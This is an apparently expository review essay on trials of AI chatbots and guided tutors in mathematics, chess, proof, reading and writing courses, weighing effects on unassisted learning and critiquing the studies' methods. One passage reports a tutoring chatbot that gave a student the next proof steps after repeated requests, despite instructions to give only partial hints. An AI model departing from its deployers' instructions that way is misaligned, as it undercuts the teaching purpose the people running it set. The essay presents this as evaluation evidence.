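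### A chatbot and a guided tutor in Turkish classrooms

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) describes the best-known trial. It took place in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty mathematics classes at a large Turkish high school. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics.

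In every session, the teacher first reviewed a topic the class had already studied and solved examples on the board. Students then worked on practice problems. Finally, they put away their books and laptops and took an exam alone, in which each problem closely resembled one they had practised. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

The classes differed only in how they practised. Some used their books and notes. Others also had laptops with a GPT-4 chat window, much like ChatGPT, and a third set had the same window with extra instructions to act as a guided tutor. The researchers assigned whole classes to these conditions. The school had already placed students in classes at random, except for honours classes, which the main analysis excludes, so the groups should have been similar at the start.

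The table shows the average for classes with books and notes, and what the researchers' estimates imply for the other two groups, out of 100:

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Open chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guided tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The open chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, which is only 5.4 points because the average exam score was low. Exam scores among students with books and notes had an SD of 27.7 points, so the effect is about −0.2 SD (−5.4 / 27.7), similar to that in the second fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues. Every version of the analysis shows a loss, but its size is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 5.4-point estimate runs from a loss of about 1 point to a loss of about 10. The simpler comparison that the researchers registered in advance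 gives a loss of 3.5 points, or 11%, and including students who skipped the background survey gives a loss of 6.9 points.

The guided tutor raised practice scores by 127% but had no detectable effect on exam scores. The confidence interval for the exam effect runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2, so a large benefit is unlikely. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have overestimated how much these students had learned.

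The trial lasted a semester but had no delayed test, because each exam came straight after practice. It also offers evidence that students with the open chatbot learned less, not that they lost skills, since they may still have learned something from each session.

### How the guided tutor worked

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the working paper by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, includes the instructions for both tools. One practice problem was to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The open chatbot received the problem with instructions to tutor the student and carefully follow the student's instructions. When a student asked for an answer, the chatbot would usually give one.

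The guided tutor also received the teachers' solution. In that solution, the given line has a slope of 2/3 and a parallel line has the same slope, so the equation is y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2), which simplifies to 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. The teachers also listed likely mistakes, such as reading the slope as 2, and described how to respond to them. The tutor's instructions were to ask for the student's work before helping, to reveal as little as possible at first, and never to give the full solution. If a student had made no progress, the tutor was to start by asking what she knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If she got the right answer unaided, the tutor was to ask her to explain it.

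The guided tutor therefore had the correct answers and withheld them from students, unlike the open chatbot. Having the correct answers mattered a great deal in 2023. When the researchers asked the open chatbot "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time.

To separate the two differences, Bastani and colleagues compared problems on which the chatbot often failed with problems on which it rarely did. They estimate that on problems it always got right, the open chatbot raised practice scores by about 36 points, slightly more than the guided tutor did. Its wrong answers therefore explain why it helped less during practice. However, the chatbot's faulty reasoning on a practice problem did not significantly lower students' scores on the matching exam problem, which it should have done if wrong explanations had misled them. Bastani and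 colleagues conclude that students were copying answers without taking in the reasoning, right or wrong.

Today's chatbots seldom get such problems wrong, so students with an open chatbot would probably score much higher in practice if the trial were repeated. Correct answers would not replace the missed practice. But the same analysis estimates an exam loss of 3.5 points for problems the chatbot always got right, and this estimate is too imprecise to exclude zero, so the trial's evidence is less certain for an accurate chatbot than for the one these students had.

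### What students asked for and what they thought they had learned

In the first session, 38% of students' opening messages to the open chatbot just repeated the question and another 29% asked for the answer. These remained the two most common openings all semester. Students with the guided tutor gradually changed how they used it, and by the fourth session their most common opening was an attempted answer, such as "is f(0) = 6". They also sent more messages and spent 13% more time with the tool than students with the open chatbot.

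After each exam, the researchers asked students how much they had learned and how well they had done. Students with the open chatbot scored worse than students with books but did not rate their learning or performance any lower. Students with the guided tutor thought they had done better on the exam than students with books, but they had not. This fits the prediction that people who rely on AI overestimate what they can do alone, and it means a school could not have detected the problem by asking its students.

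AI narrowed the gap between weak and strong students during practice but not on the exam. The working paper found no significant difference in exam losses between students with higher and lower previous grades. It therefore does not support the claim in a Microsoft review of classroom studies, which cites this trial as evidence that open chatbots harm the weakest students most.

Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, warned against reading the trial as proof that AI tutors cannot improve learning. "We tested one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering," he said in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026).

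### Twelve weeks of chess training

Two of the same researchers, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, worked with Stefanos Poulidis on a longer trial in chess clubs. Chess suits the question because computers have long played it far better than people, and the quality of their advice did not change during the trial. Glessmer (2026) reports in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* that the 216 players had trained for at least a year and about half were 18 or younger. They could earn $10 for taking part and bonuses of up to $150.

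For 12 weeks, the players kept up their usual coaching and also played training games at home against a chess program set to their level. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training* (2026), a description of the platform, when a player reached an important position, an alert told her that a best move existed but not what it was. After she moved, the program either confirmed that she had found it or showed her the best move and explained it. The researchers randomly gave one group an extra button that revealed the best move before the player chose her own.

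Both groups could therefore learn the best move in important positions, but players without the button saw it only after trying to find it themselves.

After the training, players without the button had improved their unassisted performance by 64% and players with it by 30%, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. Players with the button did better in training games at first, but the others eventually caught up. Requests for help rose from about 5 a game in the first week to 11 in the last, or one every three or four turns.

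Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reported that the gap was still there when the researchers tested players again weeks after training ended. This evidence is valuable because few AI trials include a delayed test, and because brief annoyance at losing the help can't explain a gap that lasts for weeks.

Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games, and many said that winning felt like less of an accomplishment when they used it. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing 24% fewer would have reduced a 64% gain to about 49%. The actual gain was 30%, so playing less might explain a little under half of the 34-point gap, and learning less from each game would explain the rest. An experiment with a fixed number of games would have missed the effect of playing less.

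The researchers traced most of the loss to requests for help in positions that were difficult but within the player's ability. Requests in very easy or nearly impossible positions made little difference. This agrees with research on how much help is best, since trying first should teach players the most when a position is difficult but manageable. This finding is weaker evidence than the comparison between the groups, because players chose when to ask for help.

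Stronger players overused the button as well. The button reduced learning less for more motivated players, but they still learned less than similar players who did not have it. Unlike the Turkish students, many players understood that the button was hurting their learning. One said in an interview, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." When asked what kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of players with the button chose to have no tips, which was the most popular choice.

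Both groups in the experiment trained with AI, so the result of 64% against 30% compares two ways of providing AI help. Glessmer reports that the researchers also compared these groups with players outside the study who had no access to the platform, and that both groups improved more than those players. However, the platform also gave its users 12 weeks of extra practice, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the AI tips taught them anything that extra games alone would not have.

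Chess also differs from most schoolwork because one move is often best and the computer can show it immediately. Choosing a move is almost the whole skill, so players who pressed the button handed over what they were trying to learn. A student who asks AI to find a missing reference for her essay hands over much less of the work.

### Better homework and no better exam in a proof course

In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when university students get AI help with homework for weeks and then take exams without it. The students were taking a Carnegie Mellon University course on logic, sets and writing proofs. After the first midterm, the researchers randomly assigned 75 students to get access to an AI system immediately and 78 to get it after the second midterm. The system included a chatbot and a separate feedback page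 that commented only on proofs the student had already written.

Students with early access scored 2.6 points higher on homework during that period, after adjusting for their earlier homework scores. On the second midterm, which had similar problems but no AI, they averaged 70.0, compared with 71.5 for students still waiting for access. After adjusting for first midterm scores, the difference was −2.5 points, with a confidence interval from −5.6 to +0.7. This difference could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that the system harmed students, but the interval makes a benefit of even one point unlikely.

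The trial is best understood as a test of adding a university's own AI tools to whatever students already use, not as a comparison of AI with no AI. The course let students use outside resources for homework, so some of the students waiting for access may have used ChatGPT. Also, 16 of the 75 students with early access never used the system. Both facts would tend to shrink any difference between the groups, whichever group did better.

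Once everyone had access, students who used the chatbot more scored lower on the third midterm, by about 3 points for every 100 messages. Chen and colleagues adjusted for students' previous exam scores and their confidence at the start. Adjusting for confidence mattered because students who rated theirs one point higher on a seven-point scale sent 39% fewer messages than others with the same exam score. But a student who became lost after the second midterm would probably send more messages and do badly on the third, regardless of how the chatbot affected her learning.

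Use of the feedback page had no such link with lower scores. The researchers therefore recommend against using a chatbot as a tutor and suggest tools that ask students to try first. Their advice is sensible given the chess results, but this trial only weakly supports it. Students got both tools together and chose which to use, so we can't tell from the random assignment which was better.

### Trials in which students learned more with AI

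Supporters of AI tutoring often cite a trial that Greg Kestin and colleagues ran in an introductory physics course at Harvard and published in 2025. The researchers built a tutor on GPT-4 and gave it worked solutions, with instructions to take students through them one step at a time. For one lesson, half of the 194 students used the tutor at home while the other half attended class, and the groups swapped for the following week's lesson.

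In Nigeria, Martín De Simone and colleagues tested a six-week after-school English programme in which secondary school students used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot with guidance from teachers. In the third trial, reported in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), more than 6,000 Tennessee students in grades 6 to 8 practised mathematics for one class period on software called NUMI, with or without its guided tutor.

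| Trial | What AI was compared with | When the test came | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard physics | Active learning in class, where students solve problems together with staff on hand | Straight after each lesson | Learned more than twice as much |
| English in Nigeria | Students who did not get the programme | At the end of the six weeks | About 0.3 SD higher |
| Mathematics in Tennessee | The same software without AI | One week later | About 3 percentage points higher on one practised question, in some students |

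The Harvard result is impressive because the AI tutor was compared with active learning, which usually beats lectures. Students with the tutor also typically spent less time on the lesson. But they worked alone and at their own pace, while the class moved together, so the gain may have come partly from pacing as well as from the tutor's explanations. Comparing the tutor with a version of the lesson that had the same steps and solutions but no AI would have separated the two effects. Students also took the test right after the lesson. An advantage this large may well have lasted a week, but the trial did not measure that.

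The Nigerian programme gave students teachers' attention and extra hours of English as well as a chatbot. Its result shows that the whole package worked, which is what a school considering it needs to know, but not that the same hours with teachers and textbooks would have worked less well. Microsoft, whose product the students used, reports that students who already had stronger academic records gained most and those from poorer households gained least. That counts against the hope that AI tutoring will mainly help weaker students, at least without further support.

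The Tennessee trial best isolates the effect of the AI. Students in both groups watched the same videos, answered the same kinds of questions and saw whether they were right. After a mistake, students without AI got a worked solution. Students with AI were guided through the problem in steps, and could sometimes ask for a first hint, which was a choice between a correct first step and a plausible mistake. The researchers also required a random half of all students to get three answers in a row right before moving on.

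In the group with this rule, AI made students 8.5 percentage points more likely to answer correctly on the try after a mistake. It also slowed them down, adding nearly three minutes on average before their next correct answer. A week later, 40.2% of the students with AI and 37.0% of those without it answered the question on the first practised topic correctly. For a question that students get either right or wrong, the SD at these rates is about 0.48, so the difference is

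0.031 / 0.48 ≈ 0.06 SD.

This effect is small and falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065). The researchers focused on this question because nearly all students had reached that topic, but they also looked at several other outcomes. Without the three-in-a-row rule, AI had almost no effect. But students had used the tutor for only one class period, and among those with neither AI nor the rule, practising a topic raised scores on the same kind of question by only about 4 points compared with not practising it.

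The three-in-a-row rule had a much bigger effect during practice. Among students without AI, it raised the share who got three in a row on the first exercise by 29 percentage points, but those students showed no detectable gain in learning a week later. Much educational software nevertheless treats such a streak as proof that a student has mastered a topic.

The Tennessee trial, which had the closest comparison and tested students a week later, found the smallest benefit of the three. The trials also differ in subject, students' age and hours of use, so I would not attribute its small effect to those two features alone. A good tutor used for a full year could have a larger effect than NUMI had in 50 minutes, but that would need testing.

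### Seven weeks of spaced practice

Studying with AI need not mean asking it questions. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, turned this around for 89 undergraduates who were learning multiple regression, a statistical method for predicting an outcome from several variables. Before the lesson, an AI agent asked all of them questions and probed their reasoning without giving solutions. After the lesson and a first test, the researchers randomly assigned them to three kinds of practice with the agent, in three sessions spread over seven weeks:

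| Practice sessions | Students | Final test (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asked questions, gave feedback and adapted to earlier answers | 27 | 78.2 |
| Agent asked a fixed list of questions, with no feedback | 28 | 74.6 |
| Students asked the agent whatever they liked | 34 | 67.3 |

Students in the first row scored 0.92 SD higher than those who directed their own study. Students given the fixed list of questions scored between these two groups and did not differ significantly from either. A paper quiz could have done everything the AI did for the fixed-list group. The results suggest that much of the benefit came from having to recall the material, as research on retrieval practice predicts, and that tailored questions may have added something.

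Students who directed their own sessions exchanged about as much text with the agent as the others, but markers who read the conversations judged that these students put in less effort. Their effort scores averaged 0.49 out of 1, compared with 0.85 in the adaptive group. The chess players with the button had also drifted towards easier ways of working.

The trial is small, and its result needs repeating. The researchers excluded students who had not followed the procedures, and more students remained in the self-directed group than in the other two. If the exclusions removed more half-hearted students from the question groups, those groups would look better than they should. Scores on the first test also did not predict scores on the last, even though the two were versions of the same test, which suggests that the 14 multiple-choice questions did not measure the skill well.

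All three groups used AI, so the trial can't show whether spaced practice with AI beats spaced practice without it. Akgun and Toker also do not report whether students took the final test without AI. If some students used it, their scores don't measure what they could do alone.

### Which features of help go with learning

Having students try a problem before seeing the answer has the best support. In the chess trial, the group randomly given the option to see the best move first gained half as much as the other group. NUMI's tutor gave most of its help after a student had answered incorrectly. Riedl and Bogert's *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity* found a related pattern in records of 52,000 people on an online chess platform. AI feedback on failures improved later play, while feedback on successes made it worse, but players were far more likely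 to ask for feedback after succeeding.

Limiting how often students ask AI for help seems less important than what they do between requests. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people used more help with logic puzzles when it was made cheaper. Their later skill was more closely associated with how much they had reasoned independently than with how often they had asked for help. A student who works for ten minutes, asks one question and then continues may learn more than one who waits for a hint at every step.

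A chatbot told to withhold answers may still give them. The chatbot in the proof course was instructed to give only partial hints and ask guiding questions, but it supplied the next step when one student replied "I don't know, tell me", and the step after that when the student pressed again. The Turkish tutor had firmer instructions and a teacher's list of likely mistakes for each problem. An evaluation of a guided tutor should therefore include repeated requests for the answer.

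Hints also have to be right. Another student in the proof course was counting five-card hands with exactly two jacks. The student chose 2 of the 4 jacks (6 ways), then 3 different ranks for the other cards (220 ways), then a suit for each (64 ways), which gives

6 × 220 × 64 = 84,480.

The correct count allows any 3 of the 48 other cards, which gives 6 × 17,296 = 103,776. The student had left out hands in which two of the other cards share a rank, such as two jacks, two kings and a five. The chatbot, an OpenAI model from 2024, suggested that the method counted some hands more than once, which is the opposite mistake. A student who believed it would look for duplicates that do not exist. Newer models make fewer such errors, but a wrong diagnosis can be harder to notice in a polite guiding question than in a wrong final answer.

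When hints are accurate, it seems to matter little whether a person or a machine writes them. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to work on mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Learning gains did not differ significantly between the two groups given hints. Only the ChatGPT group did significantly better than the group without hints, but in a study this small, that is poor evidence that ChatGPT's hints were better than the tutors'.

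Another option is to keep a human in charge of helping students. Oreopoulos and colleagues describe a trial by Wang and colleagues in which AI suggested responses to human tutors during lessons. Students whose tutors had this support were more likely to master mathematics topics, especially if their tutor had a low rating beforehand. Tutors with the support asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers. The students never controlled the AI, so they could not use it to skip the work.

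Guided tutors have mostly avoided the harm seen with open chatbots, but they have not reliably beaten ordinary practice. In a 90-minute programming experiment by Bassner and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues summarise, neither a hint-based tutor nor ordinary ChatGPT produced significantly larger knowledge gains than working without AI. Turkish students who practised with the guided tutor did about as well on the exam as those who used books and notes. This may be because books, notes and a teacher's worked examples were already good preparation for an exam on very similar problems. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest instead that the students may have lost interest once they realised that the tutor would not give them answers, but this is unlikely because the message logs show that students wrote more to the tutor as the semester went on.

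Outside a trial, students can also avoid a guided tutor. In the Turkish school, a teacher and a member of staff watched each class to make sure nobody opened another website, but a student doing homework at home can switch to an ordinary chatbot as soon as the tutor prompts her to show her work. A school that buys a guided tutor therefore needs to give students a reason to use it, such as regular unassisted tests on the same material.

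## Experiments on reading and writing from sources

Most of the longer trials covered mathematics, physics or chess, where students practise a method and examiners can mark each answer right or wrong. AI assistance might affect reading and writing from sources differently. A student who asks a chatbot to explain price ceilings still has to write her essay on rent control, so on-demand help could do less harm than it did in the Turkish mathematics classes. It could also do more harm, because a chatbot can write the whole essay.

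### Better answers with ChatGPT open

Many experiments on AI and writing measure only what people write while they have access to AI. Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026) asked 1,053 first-year students how their university could get more alumni to know about and use its merchandise shop. In their Bocconi University and OpenAI study, *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, some classes had ChatGPT and others did not. Answers written without ChatGPT averaged about 2.1 on a five-point scale. ChatGPT raised the average by almost 0.9 points and made the answers more like those of three experts.

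The researchers never asked students to solve a second problem alone, so the study measures performance and not learning. They write that they cannot tell whether students gained any knowledge or just ended up with a better text.

Some classes also received short training in causal reasoning, which taught students to explain why a plan should work and when it might fail. These students gave more of both kinds of explanation and had more varied ideas, but their marks were no higher. Answers with either kind of explanation tended to get lower marks. ChatGPT did raise marks, but there was no evidence that students learned from using it.

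OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) says that students "weren't simply handing over their assignments". This is an assumption, because the researchers did not trace how students arrived at their answers. OpenAI also concedes that teachers can now learn less about what a student understands from a polished final answer.

### Thirty-five minutes on an unfamiliar topic

Contractor and Reyes tested what students still knew once they could no longer use AI. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Everyone received a short introductory text. Students in randomly chosen rooms could use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, or any other AI tool. The rest could use only ordinary sources such as Google, Wikipedia and the college library's website.

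All the students then took a short test without help. About a week later, they took a longer test and wrote another essay on the same topic, again without help. The researchers had not warned them about these tasks, and nobody reported studying for them.

| Outcome | Average without AI | Effect of access to AI | Effect in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, same day | 56.3% | +7.2 points | +0.28 |
| Essay, same day, with AI allowed | 5.5 out of 10 | +0.45 | +0.34 |
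| Test, a week later | 50.0% | +3.9 points | +0.21 |
| Unaided essay, a week later | 4.5 out of 10 | +0.33 | +0.24 |

About a third of the students with access did not use the ChatGPT account, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

Rule-breaking may account for part of the same-day gain on the test. Students in the AI group were more likely to admit breaking the rules, and excluding everyone who did so cuts the effect from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules a week later, which makes those results easier to interpret, but they are less certain, with p-values of about 0.07 and 0.08. The 95% confidence interval for the later test runs from roughly zero to 0.44 SD, so there may be no lasting benefit, but a lasting loss is unlikely.

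Students with AI spent less of their time writing (down 5.3 percentage points from 53%) and more of it reading and searching (up 4.4 points from 44%). In a session of about 34 minutes, this adds only about a minute and a half of reading and searching. The control group spent about 15 minutes on these and improved by about 26 points on the tests over the session. Even if all of that improvement came from reading and searching, another minute and a half at the same rate would add only

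26 / 15 × 1.5 = 2.6 points.

The rest of the 7.2 points most likely came from explanations that helped students learn more from what they read.

### Asking for explanations and asking for drafts

Contractor and Reyes also sorted the AI users by what they had asked ChatGPT to do. The figures below compare each group with students who had no AI, in standard deviations:

| Use of ChatGPT | Share of AI users | Essay with AI | Test, a week later | Unaided essay, a week later |
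|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked with it, mainly for explanations | 61% | +0.09 | +0.24 | +0.23 |
| Did both | 27% | +0.89 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| Had it do the work, mainly drafting | 9% | +1.50 | −0.24 | −0.14 |

Students who had ChatGPT do the work handed in by far the best essays, but their advantage had disappeared a week later. They spent about a third less time reading and searching than students who asked it for explanations. There were only about six of these students (bottom row), and they chose to use ChatGPT this way. Their later scores could easily be the same as the control group's, so the results do not show that drafting with AI left them worse off than having no AI.

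The middle row suggests that some drafting with AI does little harm if students also use it to understand the topic. A university ban on all AI-written text would also affect these students. But this group was small too, and its later results are imprecise.

Contractor and Reyes also found six experiments that randomly assigned people to different ways of using the same AI tool. In four of them, people steered towards hints, structured questions or their own notes scored between 0.13 and 0.78 SD higher on later tests. In the fifth, by Franco and colleagues, written guidance made students paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores. In the sixth, the programming experiment by Bassner and colleagues, a hint-based tutor did no better than ChatGPT. How students use AI therefore seems to matter, but advising them to use it well may not be enough.

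### Learning to write from an example

Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found in *Coach not crutch* that people could learn from text AI had written for them. They taught 2,238 adults recruited online five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making a text easy to scan. One group then practised on a badly written cover letter alone, another practised with an AI tool that applied the principles instantly, and a third did not practise. Finally, everyone had seven minutes to improve a new letter without AI.

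People who practised with AI reported less effort and typed about a quarter as much as those who practised alone. Yet the letters they wrote without AI scored 0.38 SD higher, and the advantage was just as large the next day (0.41 SD).

In another of the experiments, some participants saw a letter that AI had revised but could not edit it. The next day they wrote better letters than people who had practised alone (by 0.32 SD) and did as well as people who had practised with the tool. The benefit therefore seems to come from seeing a good example, which fits the research on worked examples.

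However, practising alone was a weak comparison, because people who did it performed no better on the next day's test than people who had not practised at all. They had spent about four minutes rewriting one letter and had no good version to compare it with. The example-only result suggests that a good letter handed out on paper by a teacher would work about as well as the AI tool.

The scores are also a narrow measure, because GPT-4o graded the letters on the same five principles that the AI tool applied, so participants could do well by imitating the tool's format. Human judges saw a smaller difference. When they chose between two letters, they picked a given letter 54% of the time if its writer had practised with AI and 50% of the time if its writer had practised alone. In a third experiment, GPT-4o scored people who had practised with AI 0.20 SD above people who had received feedback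 from professional editors, but human judges rated the two groups equally.

### Harder kinds of writing

A reader can see what makes a revised cover letter good, because the sentences are short and the applicant's strengths stand out. A finished essay on rent control reveals much less about how to write one. It may show how to organise an argument or answer an objection, but not which studies the author rejected or how she realised that two of them defined "affordable" differently. Lira and colleagues make a similar point about mathematics and programming, where the final answer often doesn't show the process that produced it. They also note that their participants used AI only once.

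The cover-letter task required no research either, because participants received all the facts and only had to present them better. The Middlebury essays were harder, since students had to learn about a topic and build an argument. A week later, students who had been given AI had their largest advantage over the others in the use of evidence and examples (0.35 SD). Their advantage in organisation was smaller and not statistically significant (0.15 SD). This suggests that they knew more about gene editing or carbon capture, not that they had become much better at planning essays.

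A smaller trial also found no harm to later writing. In *Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning*, 50 undergraduates did a writing task in December 2023, either with or without a chatbot. Fourteen days later, they all wrote an essay without one. On that essay, the AI group averaged 6.50 and the control group 6.23. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.1 points worse with AI to 1.6 points better, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

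Neither this trial nor the one at Middlebury tested whether students could research a new question alone using ordinary sources. Knowing more about carbon capture is a benefit of researching it, but it doesn't show that a student can later research a different topic, such as rent control.

### Chatbots alongside a text

Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested whether it helps students to read a text before asking AI about it. They gave 334 university students in Berlin 25 minutes to study an excerpt from an economics textbook, followed immediately by a test that paid €0.25 for each correct answer. One group had only the text, another could question a GPT-4-based chatbot about it at any time, and a third could use the chatbot only after the first ten minutes.

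Students with unrestricted AI access scored 0.34 SD higher than those with only the text. Students who had to wait for access scored 0.13 SD higher than the text-only group, which was not a significant improvement, although the researchers had expected the delay to help. The difference between the two AI groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.07), so the delay may have had no effect, but it is unlikely to have helped much.

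This seems to conflict with the chess trial, in which players learned more when they had to find a move before seeing the best one. One possible explanation is that a chess player who has tried a move can compare it with the answer, while a student who has read for ten minutes may only have a list of things she did not understand. Her early confusion may also make later pages harder to follow. The timing of students' messages fits this explanation. Students who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the chatbot became available, while those with unrestricted access read for nearly six minutes on average before their first question and then gradually asked more.

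The control group could not take notes or highlight, so the experiment compares AI with a very limited way of studying. *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, by Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, compares AI with note-taking, a stronger alternative. In 2024, 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 at seven English schools studied two short history texts, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban missile crisis. Each pupil used a chatbot running GPT-3.5 for one text. For the other, some pupils took notes and some took notes while also using the chatbot. Three days later, the pupils took an unannounced test.

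Pupils remembered and understood more of a text when they had taken notes, with or without the chatbot, than when they had used the chatbot alone. Contractor and Reyes put the benefit of taking notes as well as using the chatbot, compared with using the chatbot alone, at 0.13 to 0.14 SD. The texts were under 400 words and pupils had to spend at least ten minutes on each, so they had plenty of time left after reading, and note-taking was a useful way to spend it.

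Kreijkes and colleagues did not include a group that only read, so their results do not show that the chatbot harmed anyone's learning. Together with the Berlin results, they suggest that using a chatbot may be better than reading alone but worse than taking notes. This ranking is tentative because the students, texts and chatbots differed between the studies. The more useful result for teachers is that pupils who used the chatbot still benefited from taking notes.

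### A surprise test after 45 days

Barcaui's Brazilian trial, *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, had the longest delay between task and test. He randomly assigned 120 business undergraduates to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in artificial intelligence, either with ChatGPT or without AI. They had two weeks and worked in their own time. About 45 days later, he gave them a surprise 20-question multiple-choice test. The ChatGPT group averaged 57.5% and the other group 68.5%, a difference of 0.68 SD.

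This is a large difference after a long delay, and the task resembled real coursework more closely than a laboratory session does. However, only 85 of the 120 students took the test. Barcaui also did not check whether students in the other group had used AI, although any such use would probably have made the difference smaller. The questions covered all the topics, but each student had prepared a talk on only one, so many questions may have been about topics that a student had only heard classmates present.

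There was also no test straight after the talks. Barcaui argues that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, but he assumes in his forgetting curves that both groups started at 100%. The ChatGPT group may have learned less to begin with and then forgotten at the same rate.

Students with ChatGPT reported studying for an average of 3.2 hours, compared with 5.8 hours for those without it. After adjusting for study time, Barcaui still found a 6.5-percentage-point difference in test scores. But few students with ChatGPT had a counterpart who studied for about as long without it, so the adjustment depends heavily on assumptions about how much students learn from each extra hour. The reported test statistic for the difference in hours (4.92) also does not match the averages and standard deviations in the same table, which imply about 10.8. This error does not affect the main comparison of test scores,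 but it is a reason for caution about the adjusted result.

### Brain recordings during essay writing

For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. Over three sessions, 18 people wrote with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine and 18 with no tools. The researchers used electrodes on the scalp to calculate how strongly the electrical signals at different points were linked. They reported the weakest links in the ChatGPT group, whose members also felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them.

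Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided used it. The researchers reported that the former ChatGPT users still showed weaker links, and they called the accumulating downside of relying on AI "cognitive debt".

The results from the first three sessions are not surprising. People who let ChatGPT write an essay do less composing, so the brain activity involved in composing should be weaker. They will also struggle to quote sentences they did not write, as the generation effect predicts, and quoting a sentence is a poor measure of understanding.

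The claim of lasting harm rests on the fourth session. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in a comment on the MIT study, point out that this session reused earlier essay topics and had no group that returned to a familiar topic with the same tool. Its results therefore cannot separate the effect of changing tools from the effect of seeing the topic again. Former ChatGPT users were also writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the people who had worked without tools had already done so three times.

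Stanković and colleagues calculate that the study needed about 159 participants for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The usual standard is 80%, but the 18 people in the last session are too few even for that. Stanković and colleagues also criticise the analysis of the recordings. The researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests without clearly explaining how they corrected for so many. They counted a link as significant only if it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer such links does not necessarily have weaker brain activity overall. The study's paper also gives contradictory accounts of which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session.

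The study is reasonable evidence that people are less involved in an essay when ChatGPT helps write it, but very weak evidence that using ChatGPT for a few essays makes anyone's brain work less well afterwards.

### What students thought they had learned

These experiments suggest that students often do not notice whether AI helps or harms their learning. At Middlebury, students with AI scored higher on the first test but did not think they knew more. People who practised cover letters with AI improved more than those who practised alone but did not report learning more. Most of the English pupils preferred the chatbot to note-taking and found it more helpful, even though they learned more with notes. These findings differ slightly from research on rereading, which suggests that students who rely on AI will overestimate what they can do alone.

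Using AI may correct some of students' expectations about its effects. Middlebury students who had worked without AI guessed that it would have added 25.5 points to their score on the later test. Those who had been given AI guessed that it had added 3.0 points, close to the actual effect of 3.9.

### Why the results diverge

The experiments compared AI with very different alternatives. The last column shows how the AI group did on the latest unassisted test:

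| Experiment | Comparison group | Study time | Delay before test | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor and Reyes | Ordinary web and library sources | Up to 35 minutes for both | 1 week | +0.21 SD |
| Lira and colleagues | Rewrote a letter alone | About 4 minutes for both | 1 day | +0.41 SD |
| Fischer and colleagues, unrestricted access | Read without taking notes | 25 minutes for both | None | +0.34 SD |
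| Kreijkes and colleagues, chatbot alone | Chatbot and notes | 10 to 15 minutes for both | 3 days | About −0.13 SD |
| Barcaui | Any study method without AI | 3.2 hours with AI, 5.8 without | 45 days | −0.68 SD |

Study time probably explains much of the contrast between the Middlebury and Brazilian results. At Middlebury, the control group gained about 26 points over the session and AI added about 7, so students with AI learned roughly 28% more in the same time. Suppose that ChatGPT also helped the Brazilian students learn 28% more per hour. Their 3.2 hours would then have been worth

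3.2 × 1.28 ≈ 4.1 hours

of study without AI, which is still well short of 5.8. ChatGPT could therefore have been equally good at explaining things in both trials and still have raised scores in one and lowered them in the other. The calculation assumes that each hour teaches about the same amount, and the later hours probably teach less, which would make the loss smaller.

The Middlebury students also had little reason to rush, because they could not leave the session early and correct answers improved their chances of winning $100. Barcaui's students could stop whenever they felt ready, and nobody graded their talks. Ordinary homework falls between the two, since students choose their own hours but are usually graded.

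The results also depended on what AI was compared with. AI did best against people who had little else to help them, such as readers who could not take notes and writers who had no good example, and worst against students who were working actively with the material. A school that already teaches students to take notes and test themselves should therefore expect less from a chatbot than the positive results suggest.

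The length of the delay explains less. Research on desirable difficulties predicts that AI users will fall behind as time passes, but the two experiments that tested people twice found no reversal. AI users' advantage at Middlebury went from 0.28 to 0.21 SD over a week, which could be due to chance, and the advantage in cover letters had not shrunk by the next day. Barcaui's trial cannot show whether a reversal happens over a longer period, because he tested his students only once.

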